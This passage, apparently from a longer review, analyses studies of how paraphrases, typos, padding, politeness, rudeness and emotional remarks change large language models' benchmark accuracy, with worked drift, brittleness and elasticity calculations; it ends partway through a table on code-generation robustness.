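BenchDrift scans each item for features that some rewrites need, such as names, numbers and quotation marks, then selects from 32 kinds of rewrite. Mistral-Large writes the new versions, and GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, discards those that no longer have the same answer. An average of 20.2 rewrites per item remain, although Thakur and colleagues elsewhere put the number at roughly 13. The tested model reasons in writing and answers each version once, and Llama-3.3-70B judges whether the answer is correct.

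Their word for flips is drift. Negative drift is the share of all items that a model gets right in the original wording and wrong in at least one rewrite. Positive drift is the share that it gets wrong in the original wording and right in at least one rewrite. Every item therefore belongs to one of four groups. For Phi-4, a Microsoft model, the published percentages on GSM8K correspond to these numbers of items:

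| Original wording | Rewrites | Group | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | All right | Stable correct | 191 |
| Right | At least one wrong | Negative drift | 276 |
| Wrong | At least one right | Positive drift | 29 |
| Wrong | All wrong | Stable incorrect | 4 |

The usual benchmark score counts the first two groups, which gives 467 of 500, or 93.4%. Worst-case accuracy counts only the first group, which is that score minus negative drift, or 93.4 − 55.2 = 38.2%. Best-case accuracy counts all three groups, which is the usual score plus positive drift, or 93.4 + 5.8 = 99.2%. The gap between best and worst is the sum of the two kinds of drift, here 61 points.

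Across the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, negative drift averaged 45.9% and positive drift 28.8%, which add up to a mean gap of 74.7 points. The balance between the two depends heavily on how good the model is, because a high score leaves more room for losses than for gains.

The share of correct answers that became wrong varied widely with the kind of rewrite. It was highest, at 48.9%, when the rewrite turned a problem into a series of smaller questions. It was 27.9% when the rewrite retold the problem as a story, and 11.7% even for the least harmful rewrite, a change in whitespace.

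Some rewrites also corrected many wrong answers. Putting a problem into mathematical symbols made 25.3% of right answers wrong and corrected 20.1% of wrong ones. At those rates, a model that starts at 60% accuracy would lose 15 points and gain 8, for a net loss of 7. Recasting the problem as a programming exercise, with lines such as "apple_price = 3", made 41.2% of right answers wrong and corrected 21.6% of wrong ones, which would be a net loss of 16 points for the same model. The 7-point loss is similar to those in the paraphrase studies. The programming format would lower accuracy much more, but few people would ask a question that way.

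The 48.9% figure probably includes some faulty rewrites. In Thakur and colleagues' printed example, the original problem gives the thickness of two books in millimetres and describes two others in relation to them. The rewrite, as far as they quote it, consists of questions such as how thick the third book is, without any measurements. Phi-4 replied that it had insufficient information, which would be correct if the measurements were missing. When other models did the writing, checking and judging, average negative drift fell from 45.9% to between 34 and 36%.

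Structural changes reduced accuracy only slightly in the experiment by Kostić and colleagues, but some of the most harmful rewrites in BenchDrift are also labelled structural. The two studies use the word differently. For Kostić and colleagues, it covers changes such as turning an active sentence into a passive one, which leaves a maths problem intact. In BenchDrift, it includes splitting the problem into a series of questions, which reorganises the whole task.

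Largely the same kinds of rewrite did the most harm across the tested models. Thakur and colleagues ranked the 32 kinds separately for each model, and the rank correlation (Spearman's rho) averaged 0.77 over the 28 pairs of models. They conclude that fragility depends on the rewrite rather than the model. As with the shared persona texts, however, the rankings could also be similar because some kinds of rewrite often lose information, which would hurt every model.

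For individual questions, the wording that works best varies much more from model to model. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) tested seven older models on everyday requests, each in its original wording and in ten paraphrases written by GPT-4 and corrected by hand. For each request, the study measured how similarly the models ranked the eleven wordings, using Kendall's W, which is 1 for complete agreement. W averaged 0.24, compared with the 0.14 expected from seven unrelated rankings. Knowing that stories are harder than plain paraphrases is therefore not enough to predict which questions a given model will get wrong.

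Thakur and colleagues also tested two alternative explanations for drift, the first being that rewriting merely makes problems easier. They used length as a rough measure of how much a rewrite changed the problem. Rewrites of about the original length turned 19.6% of right answers wrong, compared with 28.9% for shorter rewrites and 34.7% for those more than twice as long. The researchers take this as evidence against the first explanation, though easier problems would not explain why right answers became wrong anyway. The result suggests that larger edits cause more errors, either because models handle unfamiliar wording badly or because larger edits introduce more mistakes into the problems.

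The second explanation is that rewriting only changes answers the model was unsure of. Confidence was measured as the average probability the model gave to each token in its original answer. Rewriting the question made the model get 38.1% of its least confident right answers (below 0.85) wrong, compared with 18.5% of its most confident (0.95 or above). Confident answers were therefore less likely to change, as the research on compressed models would predict, but some still did. The measure is also crude, because much of a written solution consists of predictable words, so a model can have a high average while being unsure of the one step that decides the answer.

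### Worst-case and average accuracy

Even a very small effect of wording can produce a worst-case drop as large as Phi-4's, from 93.4% to 38.2%. Suppose that each of 20 rewrites has a 5% chance of making a right answer wrong, independently of the others. A right answer then stays right on all 20 with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%. If the model started at 90% and gained no new right answers, it would score 85.5% on a typical rewrite and 32% in the worst case.

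Phi-4 answered 467 GSM8K questions correctly, but it got 276 of them (59%) wrong on at least one rewrite. Under the same assumptions, a 4.4% chance of error per rewrite would be enough to produce this result.

Failures on different rewrites of the same question aren't independent. Across all models and benchmarks in BenchDrift, about 77% of right answers became wrong on at least one rewrite (45.9 divided by the mean reported score, 59.4). If failures were independent and the average rewrite did no more damage than a change in whitespace, 20 rewrites would turn 92% of right answers wrong at least once. Most kinds of rewrite did more damage than that, so the failures must be concentrated in certain questions, which fail repeatedly while others stay right on every rewrite. The actual loss per rewrite must then be larger than a calculation that assumes independence suggests. Thakur and colleagues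 don't report average accuracy on the rewrites, which would show the actual loss.

The experiment by Cao and colleagues shows how quickly the gap between worst-case and best-case scores widens as the number of wordings grows. They scored each response by the estimated probability that a judging model would prefer it to one from GPT-4 Turbo. For Llama-2-70B, they averaged the results over every possible set of wordings of a given size.

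| Wordings per request | Worst score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.2% | 29.2% |
| 2 | 21.0% | 37.3% |
| 5 | 14.0% | 47.6% |
| 11 | 9.4% | 54.9% |

The model, the requests and the average quality of the responses are the same in every row. Only the number of wordings tried changes, so a worst-case score means little unless that number is reported.

Average accuracy estimates how often a user who asks a question once will get a right answer, provided that the rewrites resemble what users type. Worst-case accuracy matters to a company if its customers ask the same question in dozens of ways and a single wrong answer would do serious harm. It also matters to anyone who expects people to search for a wording that fails.

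The gap also depends on the test procedure. Two of these studies tested Qwen3-8B on GSM8K problems. In BenchDrift, its accuracy ranged from 4.4% in the worst case to 88.8% in the best, a gap of 84 points. Faghih and colleagues found mixed results on 20.8% of the problems, so their gap was at most 21 points. Their paraphrases were milder, which explains part of the difference. But Qwen3-8B scored 48.0% on the original problems in BenchDrift and 93.2% in the other study. Wording can't explain that difference, so another problem, such as answers that were cut off or misjudged, may have lowered its scores in BenchDrift.

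Some differences in accuracy may also be due to chance. Even with random sampling switched off, as in BenchDrift, any edit to a prompt, whatever its style, may change how a model reasons about a problem it can barely solve. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) shows how to estimate this kind of variation. The researchers collected 20 answers per question with the original prompt and another 20 with long strings of meaningless words in front of it. They then compared randomly drawn pairs of groups of answers to the original prompt to see how large a difference arises by chance, and subtracted that from the difference they had measured between the two prompts.

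After this correction, the chance that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would correctly answer a question from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, still rose or fell by an average of 2.4 points, though its overall accuracy rose by only 0.3 points. The method would work equally well for rewrites. In BenchDrift, the nearest substitute for such a baseline is the whitespace change, which doesn't affect style. That change turned 11.7% of right answers wrong, and retelling a problem as a story turned an additional 16% wrong.

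## Typing errors, added remarks and changes of tone

Besides paraphrasing questions, users mistype words, leave out small ones, and add remarks about who they are or how they feel. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) compared such changes with paraphrases, using the same models and benchmarks.

### Fifteen ways to change a question

Six of their eight benchmarks are multiple-choice: the previously mentioned MMLU, ARC and TruthfulQA, as well as MathQA (maths word problems), LogiQA (logic puzzles) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). The other two, GSM8K and the programming benchmark HumanEval, require the model to write its own answer. The team tested OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, both from 2025, and six open models from the Llama and Qwen families.

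The 15 changes fall into four groups. Word-level errors include typos, misplaced spaces and the deletion of common words such as "of" and "to". Padding adds five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the text, which changes its layout rather than its style. Added context is a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory restatement. GPT-4o produced the paraphrases by changing the words, changing the sentence structure or rewriting freely.

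The program picks each word with a probability of 50% and then alters each character in a picked word with a probability of 50%, but it does not change equations. This produces many more typos than ordinary writing contains, so the results for typos apply to heavily damaged text.

GPT-5 compared 2,400 original questions with their altered versions to check that they could still be answered, covering the four kinds of error most likely to destroy meaning. It found five failures, so 99.8% passed. In one kind of failure, the program had split the phrase "greater than" in a way that changed the question's logic. Three experts also checked 35 examples of each kind of error on each benchmark, and their verdicts matched GPT-5's in 94% of cases.

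That agreement is less reassuring than it looks. If the model flagged almost no texts, nearly all of the disagreements must be texts that only the experts flagged, which would mean that the experts rejected about 6% of the texts. A loss of meaning in 6% of questions could explain much of a seven-point drop in accuracy.

### Errors and paraphrases compared

The table averages the loss from each change over the eight models and the six multiple-choice benchmarks. Negative numbers are gains.

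| Family | Change | Mean loss (points) | Lowest and highest loss for any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level | Typos | 7.9 | 4.3 to 9.3 |
| Word-level | Common words deleted | 6.3 | 4.6 to 8.3 |
| Word-level | Runs of extra spaces | 4.6 | 1.2 to 9.4 |
| Word-level | Words split | 2.4 | 0.5 to 6.3 |
| Word-level | Words merged | 1.3 | 0.0 to 3.8 |
| Word-level | Spaces around punctuation | 0.7 | −0.1 to 3.7 |
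| Padding | Quotation marks | 8.7 | 0.8 to 21.6 |
| Padding | Spaces | 2.5 | −1.5 to 6.3 |
| Padding | Line breaks | 1.7 | −1.0 to 8.1 |
| Added context | Persona | 3.4 | 0.1 to 14.8 |
| Added context | Emotional phrase | 1.5 | 0.0 to 4.1 |
| Added context | Explanatory restatement | 0.7 | −2.1 to 4.8 |
| Paraphrase | Sentence structure | 0.6 | −2.4 to 5.7 |
| Paraphrase | Words | 0.3 | −2.7 to 4.8 |
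| Paraphrase | Free | 0.0 | −3.2 to 4.6 |

Word-level errors are the only family of changes that substantially harmed every model. The worst error for each model lowered its accuracy by between 6.5 and 9.4 points. Comparing worst cases makes the other families look slightly less harmful, because errors include six changes and the other families only three each, but typos alone lowered accuracy by at least 4.3 points. The losses also vary between benchmarks. When Romanou and colleagues resampled the six benchmarks, the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5's worst error, a loss of 6.5 points, was 4.2 to 10.1 points.

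The largest single loss was 21.6 points, for the smallest Llama model with quotation marks around the text. A user would rarely type five quotation marks in a row, so this result is more relevant to the design of prompt templates than to how users type.

Paraphrases did little harm to accuracy. GPT-5 lost about 5 points, but the other seven models averaged slightly higher scores on the paraphrases than on the original questions. Replacing words lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, compared with 7.7 in the MMLU experiment by Kostić and colleagues, where the synonyms also replaced technical terms in the answer options.

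Romanou and colleagues offer two explanations. Models may be more robust to free rewording than to errors, or paraphrasing by a language model may make questions easier by standardising the language and producing the kind of text that models prefer. The two Llama 3.1 models gained between 1.8 and 3.2 points from every kind of paraphrase, which favours the second explanation, because robustness would only prevent a loss. But GPT-5 lost accuracy on text written by another OpenAI model, so a preference for machine-written text can't fully explain the results. Testing paraphrases written by people would help to separate the two explanations. The team cites earlier research in which human paraphrases of instructions consistently lowered scores.

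Errors also affected the two benchmarks with free answers. On HumanEval, nearly all the programs failed because the models copied the errors into their code. On GSM8K, word-level errors lowered Qwen3-32B's score by 15 points and Llama-3.3-70B's by 3 points, while added context raised Llama's score from 54% to 66%. But 54% is suspiciously low for this model, which got 95% of GSM8K problems right in another study discussed below. Many of its answers were probably in a form that the marking program could not parse, and the added context may have raised the score only by changing that form.

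### Item difficulty and prompt sensitivity

Romanou and colleagues also split the variation in a model's results into a part that comes from the items and a part that comes from the wording.

Let p_i be the share of wordings in which the model gets item i right, and let p be the average of the p_i, which is the model's overall accuracy. Each result is either 0 or 1, so the variance of all the results is p(1 − p). The variance across the wordings of a single item is p_i(1 − p_i). This is zero if the result never changes and highest, at 0.25, if the model fails on half of the wordings.

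The average of p_i(1 − p_i) over all items is the prompt part, V_prompt. The variance of the p_i around p is the item part, V_item, which is large when some items are easy in every wording and others are hard in every wording. The two add up to the total:

- V_prompt = p − mean(p_i²)
- V_item = mean(p_i²) − p²
- V_prompt + V_item = p − p² = p(1 − p)

The brittleness score is V_prompt divided by the total. For a model tested on several benchmarks, Romanou and colleagues sum V_prompt across the benchmarks, sum the totals, and divide the first sum by the second.

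Suppose a model answers three items in four wordings each.

| Item | Original | Typos | Persona | Paraphrase | p_i | p_i(1 − p_i) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Overall accuracy is 6/12, or 0.5, so the total variance is 0.25. V_prompt is (0 + 0.25 + 0)/3 = 0.083. V_item is the variance of 1, 0.5 and 0, which is 0.167. The brittleness score is 0.083/0.25, or 33%. If the model had instead got three, two and one of the four wordings right on the three items, its accuracy would still be 50%, but its brittleness score would be 83%.

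If we draw two wordings of an item at random with replacement, the chance that one result is right and the other wrong is 2p_i(1 − p_i). The brittleness score V_prompt is therefore half the average flip rate between random wordings. It counts gains and losses alike, so a high score doesn't imply that rewording lowers accuracy.

In most of the open models, the prompt part accounted for about half of the variance, and in the two commercial models it accounted for more than a quarter. These shares are upper limits because they include prediction noise, as each model answered each wording only once. A model with a 50% chance of solving an item under any wording might succeed on two of four wordings, like item 2 in the table, and the calculation would attribute the whole difference to wording. Claude Opus 4.5 ran with random sampling switched off, but hosted models can still vary a little between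 runs. The score also depends on which changes are made to the prompts, since more frequent typos would raise it for any model.

MMLU and GPQA had brittleness scores above 50%, while item difficulty dominated on the other four multiple-choice benchmarks. Romanou and colleagues attribute the high scores to saturation, arguing that if models already know most of the material, robustness to wording becomes the main difference between them. Guessing is another possible cause, especially on GPQA. If a model made a new random guess among four options for each wording, all items would be equally hard for it, so its brittleness score would be close to 100%.

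A single change to the wording also altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases.

### More errors, and errors in combination

Real messages may contain one typo or many, so the team added increasing numbers of typos, quotation marks, spaces and line breaks to the prompts for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B. Accuracy fell fairly steadily as typos accumulated. Extra spaces and line breaks made little difference however many were added, while large numbers of quotation marks caused sharp drops. The steady decline with typos suggests that an occasional typo lowers accuracy by much less than the 8 points in the table, where the program picked half of the words.

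The team also tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions altered by two changes in sequence. Most pairs lowered accuracy more than either change alone, and the worst lowered it by about 45 points. The order of the changes also mattered. For instance, deleting common words and then adding typos produces a different text from adding the typos first, because the program may not recognise a misspelt "the" as a word to delete. The second change rarely recovered the accuracy lost to the first.

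### Whether reasoning helps

A model that reasons in writing might reconstruct a garbled question before answering it. Romanou and colleagues tested this by running Claude Opus 4.5 on all six multiple-choice benchmarks with and without step-by-step reasoning. They used the three most harmful word-level errors, which were typos, deleted words and runs of spaces.

| | Original questions | Questions with errors | Loss | Wrong answers, original | Wrong answers, with errors |
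|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 92.00% | 89.21% | 2.79 points | 8.00% | 10.79% |
| With reasoning | 93.02% | 90.64% | 2.38 points | 6.98% | 9.36% |

Reasoning reduced the loss from 2.79 to 2.38 points, a drop of 0.41 points, or 15%. The paper gives 17%, which is 0.41 divided by the smaller loss. The difference is statistically significant, but with more than 80,000 questions even a tiny effect would be.

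The last two columns show that errors in the question raised the share of wrong answers by 35% without reasoning and by 34% with it. Reasoning made the model more accurate on both clean and garbled questions, but it hardly reduced this relative increase.

The same three errors lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 4.3 to 6.5 points in the main experiment, compared with 2.79 points in the reasoning test. The reasoning test left out questions where the marking program could not find an answer in the model's reply, so part of the larger loss in the main experiment may come from such replies. The reasoning test also seems to have pooled all the questions, which gives large benchmarks such as MMLU more weight.

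Garbled questions also led to worse reasoning, according to GPT-5, whose ratings of the quality of the written solutions fell by 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Solutions with high ratings were more often correct. Romanou and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps only if the errors do not disrupt it. But GPT-5's instructions included the correct answer, so it may have given higher ratings to solutions that reached it, despite being told to ignore whether they did.

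### Rude and polite questions

Typing errors damage the wording of a question, while insults and polite phrases are usually placed before the question and leave its wording unchanged. Any effect of insults or politeness on accuracy is therefore harder to explain by lost information.

In *Should We Respect LLMs?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) wrote prompts at eight levels of politeness and had native speakers confirm the order. They tested three models on 5,700 MMLU questions in English.

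| Model | Politest | Second rudest | Rudest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 60.0% | 57.1% | 51.9% |
| Llama-2-70B | 55.1% | 51.3% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 | 75.8% | 76.6% | 76.5% |

Most of the drop in the two weaker models' scores came from a single prompt, the rudest, which called the model a "scumbag". With that prompt, Llama-2-70B scored barely better than guessing. Yin and colleagues mention that models may refuse to respond to very disrespectful prompts. They marked an answer as correct if the right letter appeared anywhere in the reply, so a refusal would usually count as wrong. Llama-2's low score may therefore reflect refusals rather than bad reasoning. GPT-4's score varied between 73.9% and 79.1%, but did not consistently rise or fall with politeness. In the Chinese and Japanese tests, the best results mostly came from prompts in the middle of the politeness scale.

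A much smaller experiment had the opposite result. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) used ChatGPT to generate 50 multiple-choice questions and made several versions of each by adding short opening phrases, ranging from "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" to "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" GPT-4o answered every version ten times, giving only a letter. Its accuracy rose at each step from very polite (80.8%) through neutral (82.2%) to very rude (84.8%).

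With 50 questions, each one is worth 2 points, so the 4-point gap amounts to two questions. Dobariya and Kumar found the difference highly significant, but their test compared the ten runs. Repeated runs only measure how consistently GPT-4o answers these 50 questions, while a general claim about rudeness requires the gap to appear with other questions too. Even if only two questions changed, both in favour of rudeness, the standard error of the difference across questions would be about 2.8 points, so a 4-point gap could easily arise by chance.

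Later experiments support this. In a larger study, also called *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2026) retested GPT-4o on the same 50 questions in February 2026. The model scored 82.2% with very polite phrases and 82.6% with very rude ones, so the gap had shrunk from 4 points to 0.4. The neutral version now scored lowest, at 80.4%.

*Does Tone Change the Answer?* (Cai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used phrases from the original experiment on 1,446 questions from six academic subjects. It tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, and calculated the uncertainty across questions. The very rude version did worse than the neutral or very polite one in 27 of 36 comparisons, and better in only five. This is the opposite of the result from the 50 questions, but the differences are small.

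Four of Cai and colleagues' 54 comparisons within single subjects were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce two or three. The largest differences were in philosophy, where very rude phrases lowered accuracy compared with neutral ones by 3.1 points for GPT-4o mini (95% interval 0.8 to 5.4) and 3.2 points for Llama 4 Scout (0.9 to 5.6). Llama's accuracy still fell by 1.9 points (0.7 to 3.1) when they combined philosophy with law and history. This is their best evidence that an insult can lower accuracy. Gemini showed no significant effect in any subject.

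### Seven tones and two procedures

In their 2026 study, Dobariya and Kumar also tested four models on 570 MMLU questions, ten from each subject. They added two extreme tones, flattery and threats, and again asked for only a letter. Later that year, in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Dobariya (2026) gave the same models the same questions, but with new phrases of roughly equal length and an instruction to reason step by step. The table gives the worst and best tone for each model.

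| Model | Letter only: worst | Letter only: best | Step by step: worst | Step by step: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 79.3% (threat) | 81.3% (neutral) | 87.8% (neutral) | 89.0% (rude) |
| ChatGPT-5-nano | 71.2% (threat) | 82.4% (neutral) | 86.2% (polite) | 87.0% (very rude) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4% (neutral) | 90.7% (threat) | 87.7% (rude) | 90.1% (neutral) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 60.5% (flattery) | 73.0% (polite) | 85.3% (rude) | 88.2% (neutral) |

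No tone was best for every model, and each model's best tone changed between the two experiments. The neutral tone went from best to worst for ChatGPT-4o and from worst to best for Gemini 2.5 Flash. If 10% of answers flipped between two tones, the standard error of the difference would be 1.3 percentage points (√(0.10 / 570)). Gaps of one or two points between the best and worst of seven tones are therefore to be expected by chance.

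The gaps of 11 and 12 points in the letter-only test are much too large for that. Flattery lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's score by 10.4 points compared with the neutral tone, and threats lowered it by 6.7 points. Both losses are significant in a test across questions. But the flattering and threatening phrases were several sentences long, while the neutral version had no phrase, so length or distraction may have lowered the scores instead of tone. With phrases of 18 to 25 words and step-by-step reasoning, no model's scores varied by more than 3 points. Both the phrases and the procedure changed, so it is impossible to say which made the models steadier.

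Another problem is that the new rude phrase told the model not to "give any extra text" and to answer immediately, which contradicts the instruction to reason step by step. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote its shortest answers and got its lowest score with this phrase. It may have lost accuracy because it reasoned less, in which case a polite request for a quick answer would have had the same effect. Tone changed the length of answers far more than their accuracy. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite wrote 44% less with the neutral phrase than with the polite one.

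Tone can have a large effect on a model's accuracy on a single question. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each of 198 GPQA questions 100 times with "Please answer the following question" and 100 times with "I order you to answer the following question". On one question, the share of correct answers differed by 61 percentage points between the two wordings, and on another it differed by 63 points in the opposite direction. With 100 runs of each wording, random variation would rarely produce a difference above 15 or 20 points, so the wording did affect the answers to these questions.

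Over the whole set of questions, the effects nearly cancelled out. Meincke and colleagues counted how many questions each model got right in all 100 runs, in at least 90 and in at least 51. Only one of the six comparisons between the two wordings was significant. When the prompt said "please", the share of questions that GPT-4o mini got right in at least 51 runs was 6.6 percentage points higher. The results look more like the changes in answers that any small edit to a prompt can cause than like a response to courtesy.

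Most of these studies count correct answers to multiple-choice questions. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) instead examines how politeness affects the quality of replies in several languages, as the effect of tone may differ between languages.

### Emotional remarks

People also express emotions in their prompts. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write sentences of five to eight words, such as "I'm seriously freaking out about this decision!", to express happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise. They put these sentences before questions from six benchmarks and tested Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2 with random sampling switched off.

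Adding an emotional remark usually changed accuracy little, and no emotion was consistently best. Results varied most on SocialIQA, the social-situations benchmark that Arora and colleagues also used. Zhao and colleagues suggest that emotional remarks are more likely to interfere when the question is about feelings and intentions. On medical exam questions, changing "I am angry" to "I am extremely angry" made little further difference. In Brittlebench, too, emotional phrases lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points on average. In *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*, Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026) found changes of about 2% or less in GPT-4o mini, but did not test whether they were significant.

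Because a model had written the remarks, Zhao and colleagues also asked four graduate students to write some. Qwen3-14B's accuracy was similar with both kinds. The comparison used only 219 medical questions and could have missed a small difference, since its standard error would be about 2 points at a flip rate of 10%.

They also trained a small network to choose the emotion for each question, which worked better on average than using one fixed emotion. This is consistent with the politeness experiment, where a phrase that helped on one question hurt on another.

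The team also tested four models on GSM8K, comparing emotional remarks placed before, within or after the problem with emotional paraphrases of the problem itself. Remarks before the problem lowered accuracy by at most 1.8 points, and moving them made little difference. The paraphrases lowered it by 1.3 to 7.8 points. Surprised paraphrases caused the largest drop for all four models, between 6.6 and 7.8 points, while a surprised remark before the original problem lowered accuracy by at most 1.6. All four models received the same paraphrases, so faulty rewriting may again be the cause.

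## Programming tasks reworded by machine

On CoQA, a model could lose marks for putting the right name in a full sentence. Code generation tasks avoid this problem because the tester runs each program on a set of inputs and checks only its outputs, so the program can use any variable names, comments or method and still pass.

Many of the experiments use HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks that OpenAI published in 2021. Each task gives the name and inputs of a function, followed by a docstring, which describes what the function should do and usually includes examples.

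### Where tests can mislead

The tests call a function by its exact name, so a program that misspells the name fails even if its logic is right. Typing errors copied from the prompt also caused the HumanEval failures that Romanou and colleagues found. Experimenters can prevent these failures by rewriting only the description and leaving the function's name and inputs unchanged.

A rewrite can also drop a condition. If "return the unique elements in ascending order" becomes "get rid of the repeats", a program that leaves the list unsorted does what the user asked but fails the tests. *From Failing to Passing* (2026) cites earlier work in which ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete descriptions lowered pass@1 by 20 to 40%. A few rewrites with missing conditions could therefore outweigh a real effect of style.

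Weak tests let wrong programs pass. *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (Rabbi, Ding and Yang, 2025) describes a Java program that should return the unique elements of a list in sorted order but never sorts them. It passed the original test because Java happened to store those numbers in the right order, then failed on a list of negative numbers. The original benchmark had about seven tests per task, and Rabbi and colleagues used more than 700.

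### Tasks in the voices of different programmers

*Prompt Stability in Code LLMs* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reworded HumanEval tasks to sound like programmers in different moods. Its method, PromptSE, combines eight emotional states (focused, excited, confident, tired, calm, anxious, frustrated and stressed) with personality traits such as experience and working style. A template describes how each kind of programmer writes. For example, a focused programmer uses concise, declarative sentences, while a cautious one prefers words such as "ensure" and "stable".

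DeepSeek-Chat rewrote each of the 164 tasks 30 times at each of three strengths, for a total of 14,760 rewrites. Strength 0.1 meant light changes to vocabulary, 0.2 meant moderate changes to style, and 0.3 meant a substantial transformation. Fourteen open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families then wrote 16 programs for each prompt.

The function's name and input types stayed the same, so renamed functions should not have caused failures. Ma and colleagues protected less well against lost conditions. They relied on the templates and on removing duplicates to exclude rewrites that changed the meaning, but neither step checks that every condition in the original is still there.

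### Elasticity and AUC-E

PromptSE first gives each prompt a score, which is the share of its 16 programs that pass the tests. Programs to which the model assigned a higher probability count for more. Elasticity then measures how close the scores of the rewrites are to the score of the original:

- Elasticity = 1 − the average of |original score − rewrite score|

Suppose all programs have equal weight and 12 of 16 pass with the original wording, a score of 0.75. With three rewrites, 16, 12 and 8 programs pass, for scores of 1.00, 0.75 and 0.50. The absolute differences from the original score are 0.25, 0 and 0.25, which average 0.17, so the elasticity is 0.83.

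Some commercial models do not provide probabilities, so Ma and colleagues also define a simpler version that uses pass rates and averages the rewrites before comparing them with the original. Gains and losses therefore cancel out, as they do in a benchmark's average accuracy. In the example, the rewrites average 0.75, the same as the original, so the simpler elasticity is a perfect 1. The two versions still ranked the 14 models similarly, with a Spearman's rho of 0.72.

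AUC-E, short for "area under the curve of elasticity", combines the average elasticities E at the three strengths:

- AUC-E = [E(0.1) + 4 × E(0.2) + E(0.3)] / 9

For elasticities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70, AUC-E is (0.90 + 3.20 + 0.70) / 9 = 0.53. Ma and colleagues describe it as a scale from 0 to 1, but the weights add up to only 6, so even a model that never changes scores 6/9, or 0.67. Dividing by 6 would give an ordinary weighted average, 0.80 in this example. The published AUC-E values run from about 0.40 to 0.65, equivalent to average elasticities of about 0.61 to 0.97.

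Elasticity also counts random variation as instability. If a model had a 50% chance of writing a correct program whatever the wording, the share of correct programs would differ by about 0.14 on average between two sets of 16, so its elasticity would be 0.86. Most of the tested models had elasticities between 0.75 and 0.85. Some of the shortfall from 1 would remain even if the wording stayed the same. Chance can't explain all of it, because tasks that a model always or never solves add no random variation.

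Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026), in *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, look for the smallest change to a task description that makes a model's program wrong. A model is robust on this measure if only large changes make it fail. They could confidently rank four older models, including Codex and Llama 2.

### Results by strength and emotion

Pass rates changed by an average of 7.8 percentage points at rewriting strength 0.1, 8.2 at 0.2 and 7.8 at 0.3. These averages count gains and losses alike, so they do not show whether pass rates rose or fell overall. The probability-weighted scores mostly declined slightly as the rewriting became stronger.

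Surprisingly, substantial rewrites changed the pass rate no more than light ones. DeepSeek-Chat was told how strongly to rewrite the tasks, but its rewrites may have differed less than intended. Almost any edit may disrupt the tasks a model can barely solve, with further edits adding little. The changes could also be random variation, which would be about the same at every strength.

Ma and colleagues report that emotional wording produced an average absolute change of 24.2 points for the Qwen family, 20.7 for DeepSeek and 19.7 for Llama. These averages combine all eight emotions, so they do not show whether an anxious request does more harm than a calm one. They are also much larger than the changes of about 8 points when results are grouped by emotional strength, probably because each average covers fewer rewrites, so gains and losses cancel out less.

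### Whether accuracy and stability are linked

Ma and colleagues conclude that performance and stability are "decoupled", meaning that a model's pass@1 is a poor predictor of its stability. They base this on a Spearman's rho of −0.433 between pass@1 and AUC-E across the 14 models, with a p-value of 0.122. If the two were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would occur about 12% of the time.

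This non-significant result does not rule out a link between accuracy and stability. With 14 models, rho must be beyond about ±0.54 to be significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation were −0.43, a study of this size would detect it only about a third of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.875 to 0.249, so the data are compatible with a strong tendency for more accurate models to be less stable, no link, or a weak tendency in the other direction.

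Ma and colleagues also divide the models into four groups by high or low performance and high or low stability, with three or four models in each. With so few models, a split this equal could easily occur even if performance and stability were moderately correlated.

Elasticity is also biased towards weak models. The lowest pass@1 in the study was about 3%, and the results of a model that fails nearly every task in every wording can't change much, so its elasticity is close to 1. Some of the negative correlation may therefore come from how elasticity is calculated. Comparing models only on tasks that each solves about half the time would be fairer.

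*RealSWE* (2026) turns tasks from large software projects into realistic user requests. It left out one possible source partly because the best of four tested models solved none of its tasks even from the original descriptions, so rewording could not have lowered accuracy.

### Names, documentation and layout in three languages

Rabbi and colleagues tested six open models, released between 2022 and 2024, on HumanEval translated into Java, C++ and JavaScript. They changed the prompts in 29 ways taken from *ReCode* (2022), an earlier test for Python. Ten affect the documentation, seven the function's name, six the code already in the prompt and six the layout. For each kind of change, they made five versions of every task and generated one program per version.

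Under the strict scoring rule, a task counts as solved only if all five programs pass, while under the lenient rule at least three must pass. The table shows averages over the three languages for the two newest models, Magicoder-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The last two rows start from higher scores because those prompts already contain about half of a solution.

| Part of the prompt changed | Original | All five must pass | Three of five must pass |
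|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 56.8% | 34.8% | 51.0% |
| Existing code | 71.5% | 48.0% | 57.3% |
| Layout | 71.5% | 62.0% | 71.7% |

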